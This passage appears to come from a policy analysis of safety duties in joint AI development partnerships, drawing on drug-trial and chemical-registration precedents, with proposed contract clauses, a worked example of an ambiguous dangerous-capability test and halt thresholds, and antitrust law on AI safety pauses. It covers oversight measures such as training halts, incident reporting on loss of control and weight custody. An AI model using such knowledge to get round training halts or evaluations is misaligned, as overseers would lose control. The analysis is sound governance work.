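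A company can file some or all of its data separately if joint filing would cost too much or reveal sensitive business information, or if it disagrees with the lead registrant about the data. ECHA's *Cost sharing between co-registrants with different data requirements* (2017) includes the example of a company that uses its own data on a chemical's physical properties but still needs the shared results of animal tests.

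Some companies, especially those registering smaller quantities of a chemical, opted out of joint filings because managing the group could cost more than the tests, according to CHEManager's *Roles Under REACH (Part 4)*. ECHA then had to examine several sets of data on the same chemical.

Companies have also argued over whether a lead registrant can keep others out. In one dispute, ECHA gave a company that wanted to file all its own data access to the joint registration. The lead registrant appealed and lost. ECHA's appeal board held that the agency must admit such a company without first checking whether the company had made "every effort" to reach an agreement (*Board of Appeal decision on a joint submission dispute*). ECHA's practice of requiring an agreement with the lead registrant was also at issue in a case brought by BASF, which the EU General Court decided in 2019 (*Judgment of the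 General Court*).

A lead AI developer could similarly use control of the test results to overcharge a partner or delay its release. But there is less reason to discourage repeated tests of an AI model, because they do not harm animals and a second team may find something the first one missed.

### The default rules compared

No AI law appears to have a complete version of any of these rules.

| Regime | Who has a duty that the agreement leaves out? | AI equivalent | Does AI law have it? |
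|---|---|---|---|
| EU drug trials | Every co-sponsor | Every co-developer has any safety duty that the contract doesn't assign | No. The Commission usually treats a consortium's coordinator as the provider |
| US drug trials | The sponsor | The lead developer keeps the duty, and regulators can penalise a partner that fails in a duty it took on | Partly. An EU provider keeps its duties, but contractors do not answer to the Commission for them |
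| US federally funded studies | Each hospital, for the people in the study there | One evaluator tests the model, but each partner is responsible for its own copy | No law requires a shared evaluator, though US states hold each large developer to its own framework |
| EU chemicals | Each company, for its own registration | One partner files the shared tests, and each partner files what it changed | Partly. An EU company that becomes the provider of a modified model can limit its general paperwork to the changes |

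Suppose companies A and B each have a copy of a joint model. Their contract assigns the biology tests to A and the security of the weights to B, but doesn't cover retesting if B trains its copy further. The European trial rule would require both companies to make sure that copy was retested, while the American one would give that duty to the lead developer. Under the hospital and chemical rules, B would be responsible because it changed its own copy.

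Under current AI law, perhaps nobody would have to retest B's copy. In the EU, if A is the provider and B's extra training is small, B probably doesn't become a provider, and A may never hear about the change. In California, B might count as a developer of the original model but would have to retest only if its own framework required it.

Outside AI law, Europe already has a similar rule for joint controllers of personal data. The AI Act requires written agreements between providers of high-risk AI systems and the companies that supply parts of them. That requirement is due to apply from December 2027 and does not specify who is responsible for a duty that the agreement leaves out.

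The European trial rule seems best for two labs of similar strength, because both would have a reason to write a thorough contract. The rule would be harsh on a university that supplied only one dataset, so lawmakers could limit it to partners that hold the weights or can change the model. Where one partner is clearly in charge, the American rule is simpler.

The three jobs for co-sponsors would also be useful in AI. The partners could easily choose who notifies the regulator and who answers its questions. Corrective measures would be harder, because the company responsible might be unable to switch off another partner's copy of the model. The partners would have to give that company the power to do so before they exchanged the weights.

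### Can these rules work without agreed tests?

One objection to the comparison with AI labs is that drug and chemical companies know fairly well what duties they are dividing. REACH specifies what information each company needs, based largely on how much it makes or imports, and laboratories follow published test methods. Trial sponsors decide what to measure before they enrol the first patient.

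AI developers use some of the same tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which SpaceXAI used on Grok 4.5. But they have not agreed on how hard to try to elicit a dangerous ability or on which score should trigger safeguards. A contract that assigns "the biology evaluation" to a partner could mean a day of multiple-choice questions or months of trials with novices. The partner could do the minimum and say it had met its obligation.

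A default rule can work even without an agreed safety test, because it only decides who has to act. Many of the duties, such as notifying a regulator, protecting the weights or reporting a theft, don't depend on a test. For evaluations, the rule would at least make a company responsible for choosing a method and defending it to the regulator. American review boards have operated for decades without validated measures of how well they protect people.

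That experience is only partly reassuring, because a board can do everything the rules require without anyone knowing how much good it does. A default rule for AI could likewise keep partners from forgetting a test without ensuring that the test is a good one.

Joint filing depends much more on agreed methods, because every partner would rely on the same results. If the lead developer's test missed a dangerous ability, the mistake would affect every partner's version. Until test methods improve, AI partners should be free to run their own tests and send regulators their own conclusions, much as a chemical company can when it disagrees with the lead registrant.

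## What can partners write into their agreement, and does competition law allow it?

Until lawmakers adopt default rules like those for drug trials, AI partners have to write any missing safety duties into their joint development agreement. Competition law probably allows this if the duties concern only the joint model. The legal risk is much higher if the partners also agree to slow development of the models they build separately.

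### Seven clauses

No AI company appears to have published a joint development agreement with a full set of safety terms. The clauses in the table would fill most of the gaps in the partnerships described earlier.

| Clause | What the partners would agree | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible developer | One named company deals with regulators, and the others must give it the records it needs | Each partner can treat the model as the other's |
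| Governing framework | A dated version of a safety framework applies, and the stricter threshold wins if the partners' thresholds differ | The partners have promised different things |
| Testing plan | When tests take place, who runs them, and which checkpoints and data the testers can use | Nobody has everything the tests require |
| Right to halt | Either partner can stop the training run on stated safety grounds | One partner's pause does not bind the other |
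| Incident reporting | Each partner tells the others within 24 hours about a theft, a loss of control or an alarming test result | The company with the legal duty to report may not know |
| Control of weights | Where copies may be stored, who can open them, and which further training needs consent | A partner can change its copy in private |
| Exit and change of owner | What happens to each copy, and which duties continue | Ending the contract does not remove the files |

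A right to halt achieves little if the other partner can carry on with its own copy of the weights, or if the partner holding the right never sees the test results. Partners therefore have good reason to negotiate access to the test results and control of the weights first.

### An ambiguous biology test

Suppose Lab A and Lab B are training a model on B's chips, and both have the latest checkpoint. A's framework requires a halt if the model can complete at least 50% of virology tasks of a certain kind. B has no such rule. On day 60 of a 100-day run, their joint team gives the model 150 of these tasks and it completes 69, or 46%. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 54%, so the true rate could be on either side of A's threshold.

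| What the contract says | What happens on day 60 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A can withdraw its staff and data, but B can keep training | The model may pass A's threshold after A has lost sight of it |
| Mutual veto: training continues only if both agree | A refuses, so training stops | A needs no good reason, and nothing restarts the run |
| The stricter rule applies | A's threshold covers the whole project, but it is unclear whether 46% crosses it | The result depends on how the partners worded the rule |
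| A neutral evaluator decides | Training pauses while the evaluator runs more tests | This takes time, and the new result may also be ambiguous |

Even with A's threshold fixed at 50%, the wording of the stricter rule greatly affects when training must stop. If the partners go by the model's actual score, training continues at 46%. If they must halt when the top of the confidence interval reaches 50%, a score of about 42% stops the run. If they halt only when the bottom of the interval reaches 50%, training continues until the model scores about 58%.

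A neutral evaluator could give the model another 450 tasks, which would narrow the interval to about four percentage points on either side. If the model completed 45% of all 600 tasks, the whole interval would be below the 50% threshold and training could resume. If it completed 47%, the top of the interval would still be just above the threshold, so the partners need a rule for close results even with an evaluator.

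The best combination seems to be A's threshold, an automatic pause if the interval includes that threshold, and a neutral evaluator with a deadline. B could reasonably object to the cost of false alarms. If its chips rent for $3 an hour, leaving 50,000 of them idle costs $3.6 million a day, although B could use them for other work during a pause.

### Deadlock and commercial vetoes

Under a mutual veto, A and B could disagree about the test for months. Joint venture contracts often send a deadlock to the two chief executives and, if they cannot agree, let one partner buy out the other. But a buyout does not resolve whether the model is dangerous, and B could buy A's share and continue the run without anyone to object. To prevent this, the contract could keep the run halted until the evaluator has decided, even if ownership changes.

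A partner could also use its veto for commercial gain. For example, it might stop the joint run because it plans to launch its own model next month. The contract could require the partner to give a written reason based on a test result, and could end the halt after 14 days unless the evaluator upheld it. Making the partner pay for every halt the evaluator rejects would discourage honest warnings as well as bad excuses, so sharing the cost of short halts seems better.

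B might want to go further and bar A from working on its own rival model during a halt. That would remove much of A's temptation to misuse the veto, but it would also restrict competition outside the joint project.

### When a partner leaves or changes owner

If A leaves with a checkpoint, B can ask a court to order its deletion, but neither B nor the court can easily check that A has deleted every copy. Prevention is more reliable. The partners could encrypt stored checkpoints and divide the key so that neither could open one alone. This works less well during training, because the machines have to use unencrypted weights and, in this example, B controls the machines. A would need access logs and a right to inspect them.

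If each partner insists on keeping a copy of the weights, the duties to retest that copy and to warn the other partner have to continue after the project ends. Each could also promise to pass the weights only to companies that accept the same terms.

The agreement needs a separate clause for a sale like SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, because the other partner would have to act before the buyer gained access to the shared files. The clause could require notice before the sale closes, let the other partner stop sending checkpoints, and require the company being sold to delete its copies or move them to a neutral custodian.

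Bankruptcy is harder to plan for because US law often prevents a company from ending a contract just because its partner has gone bankrupt, and whoever manages the bankrupt company's assets may want to sell the weights to pay its creditors. A divided key would probably protect the weights better than a right to end the contract.

### Could outsiders see or enforce the terms?

Outsiders usually can't enforce the agreement, because courts generally require that the partners intended to give them that right, and commercial contracts often rule this out. The partners could let one named body, such as the neutral evaluator, ask a court to enforce a halt. The partners would probably accept that more readily than lawsuits from the general public.

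The partners could also publish the safety clauses and keep the prices secret, or copy the clauses into their safety frameworks, which US state attorneys general can enforce against large developers. Otherwise, the public may learn the terms only if a regulator discloses them or the partners go to court.

### Why a halt can look like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on anticompetitive agreements, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most of them under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the companies' reasons. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output. Two labs that agree to stop developing and releasing models could appear to be limiting output.

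Safety may not be an adequate defence to a competition claim. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites a 1978 case in which an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might be more sympathetic to AI labs because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders, but the labs' lawyers cannot assume that it would be.

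A firm commitment, compliance checks and penalties for breaking the deal make a pause effective, but they also create legal risk because they help prove that competitors made an agreement.

In his earlier paper, Felstead applied the law to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that labs pause when a model fails its safety tests. Labs run little antitrust risk if each decides for itself whether to pause, because there is no agreement, but considerable risk if they contract with each other to do so. An arrangement in which each lab signs separately with the same auditor would be easier to defend, though one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's products. If a law required the pause, obeying it would not break antitrust law.

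### Restrictions inside a genuine joint venture

A and B are in a better legal position than competitors that only agree to slow down, because they are building something together. In 2006 the Supreme Court held that it was not *per se* illegal for a joint venture between Texaco and Shell to charge one price for petrol sold under both brands, because the venture was setting the price of its own products. By similar reasoning, A and B should be able to decide when to stop training their joint model.

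The comparison is imperfect because Texaco and Shell had combined their petrol businesses in that part of the country, while A and B would keep competing with their other models. Courts are more likely to accept a restriction if the venture reasonably needs it. A temporary halt to the joint run should meet that standard, but a promise by A to delay a separate model probably would not. The neutral evaluator also creates less risk here than in Alaga and Schuett's scheme, because a failed test would stop only the model that failed.

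EU law is similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice held that a plan by Irish beef processors to cut capacity together had such an object, even if they only wanted to rescue an industry in crisis. An agreement can still be lawful if it brings benefits that consumers share, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition.

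Joint research gets more protection because a 2023 EU regulation automatically exempts many research agreements. Competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less. Two leading labs might exceed that, and it is hard to calculate a share for a kind of model nobody sells yet. Partners that don't qualify have to assess for themselves whether the agreement is legal, and may have to defend it later.

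Under the EU exemption, A and B could agree not to do competing research in the same field during the joint project, but they would lose the exemption if they extended the ban to unrelated fields or continued it after the project ends. B's proposal to stop A's rival model during a halt might therefore be easier to defend in Europe than in the United States.

### What a US notification protects

Partners can reduce their antitrust risk under the US National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. Courts must judge a joint venture the Act covers under the rule of reason, even if the partners notify no one. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff can generally recover only its actual losses from the conduct they described, plus interest and costs, instead of three times those losses.

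Notification does not make the venture immune, and the government can still sue to stop it. The agencies publish the partners' names and the venture's general aims, so the public would learn that the project exists but not what its safety terms are.

The Act covers research, testing and production, which should include training and evaluating a joint model. But it excludes agreements that restrict how the partners market, distribute or provide products. Felstead concludes that a development pause may fall outside the Act. The Act seems fairly likely to protect an agreement to halt the joint training run, but it is less certain to protect one about when each partner may release the model. It would almost certainly not protect a promise to delay the partners' separate models.

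The Act also excludes exchanges of price, cost and marketing information that the venture does not reasonably need. A joint testing team should therefore share test results but keep the companies' prices and launch plans for other models out of its meetings.

### Do AI labs need an exemption?

Felstead's 2025 paper proposes amending the Act to cover safety pauses that have narrow triggers, a time limit and a transparent review process. It would also exempt the sharing of information about dangerous models, much as a 2015 law does for cybersecurity threats. Finally, it calls for the Justice Department and the FTC to issue new guidelines with a safe harbour for joint safety research.

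The US antitrust agencies withdrew their old guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and are working on an update, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The old guidelines had a safe harbour for research if at least three other independent projects could serve as close substitutes. Frontier labs might struggle to meet that condition.

Partners can already ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it says whether it intends to challenge a planned venture. Private parties can still sue after the review, and the department can still change its mind. The department can also decline to give a view, which might leave the partners more worried than before.

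In an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" safety cooperation through a standards body or waivers, according to Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. Three days later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the companies did not need a waiver to coordinate on safety. He cited the airline industry as a precedent, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

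Lehane is probably right about sharing safety information, but Amodei's caution makes more sense for an agreement to slow development. Such an agreement is more like airlines agreeing to delay new routes, which would be much harder to defend under competition law.

The proposed exemption has met strong opposition. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because they could use the two to protect themselves from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismisses the request as a ruse. A Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, suggests that the administration is also critical of the request.

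A narrower bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. It would help with the incident-reporting clause but, as Claims Journal describes it, would not protect an agreement to halt. Senators tried to attach an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

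In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November whether competitors that agree to slow the release of new capabilities need special protection. The experts considered whether existing antitrust law already allows safety cooperation or whether agencies need to give clearer guidance. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves labs more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

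### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide and argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

Their main evidence is public. They point to Amodei's essay and to the supportive replies that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis posted the same day (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several labs called for government support for a global effort to slow automated AI development.

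The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. They also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The delay Anthropic announced in November would seem lawful under their theory if the company decided on it alone.

The court does not appear to have ruled on the claims yet. The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behavior by competitors is not enough to prove one. Publicly supporting a proposal is different from promising to carry it out. The companies could also argue that subscribers suffered no measurable loss.

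A and B could not use the first of these defences, because their contract would be written proof of an agreement. They would instead have to show that the contract's restrictions served a genuine joint project. The contract should therefore explain why the project needs each safety clause and state that both partners remain free to develop and release their other models.

### Could a new standards body write common terms?

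Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The idea came from Hassabis's proposal for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers (Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)).

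The body would set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. It would also clarify how labs should carry out their voluntary commitments, according to 李 in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. This work could easily produce several of the clauses A and B need, including a list of approved neutral evaluators and a rule for ambiguous results. The oil industry already has model operating agreements that companies adapt for each project, but there is no public sign that the AI body plans to write a model agreement.

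The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI may have limited reach. The founders have not settled who can join, and the working group does not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models. A partner that stayed outside could still adopt the authority's terms by contract. The founders also have not set out any enforcement powers, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

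FINRA is a weak precedent for enforcement because most US brokers must join it by law, and a government agency oversees it and approves most of its rules. The three labs also wanted federal oversight at first, but went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. Without that oversight, a rule requiring all members to halt when one model fails a test could look like the pausing agreement that worries Felstead.

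The 1993 Act gives standards bodies some protection if their procedures are open, balance different interests and allow appeals. A body that three leading labs controlled might not qualify. Even if it did, the protection would cover the body, not the companies taking part. It would be safer for the body to publish model clauses for joint projects and let partners choose whether to use them.
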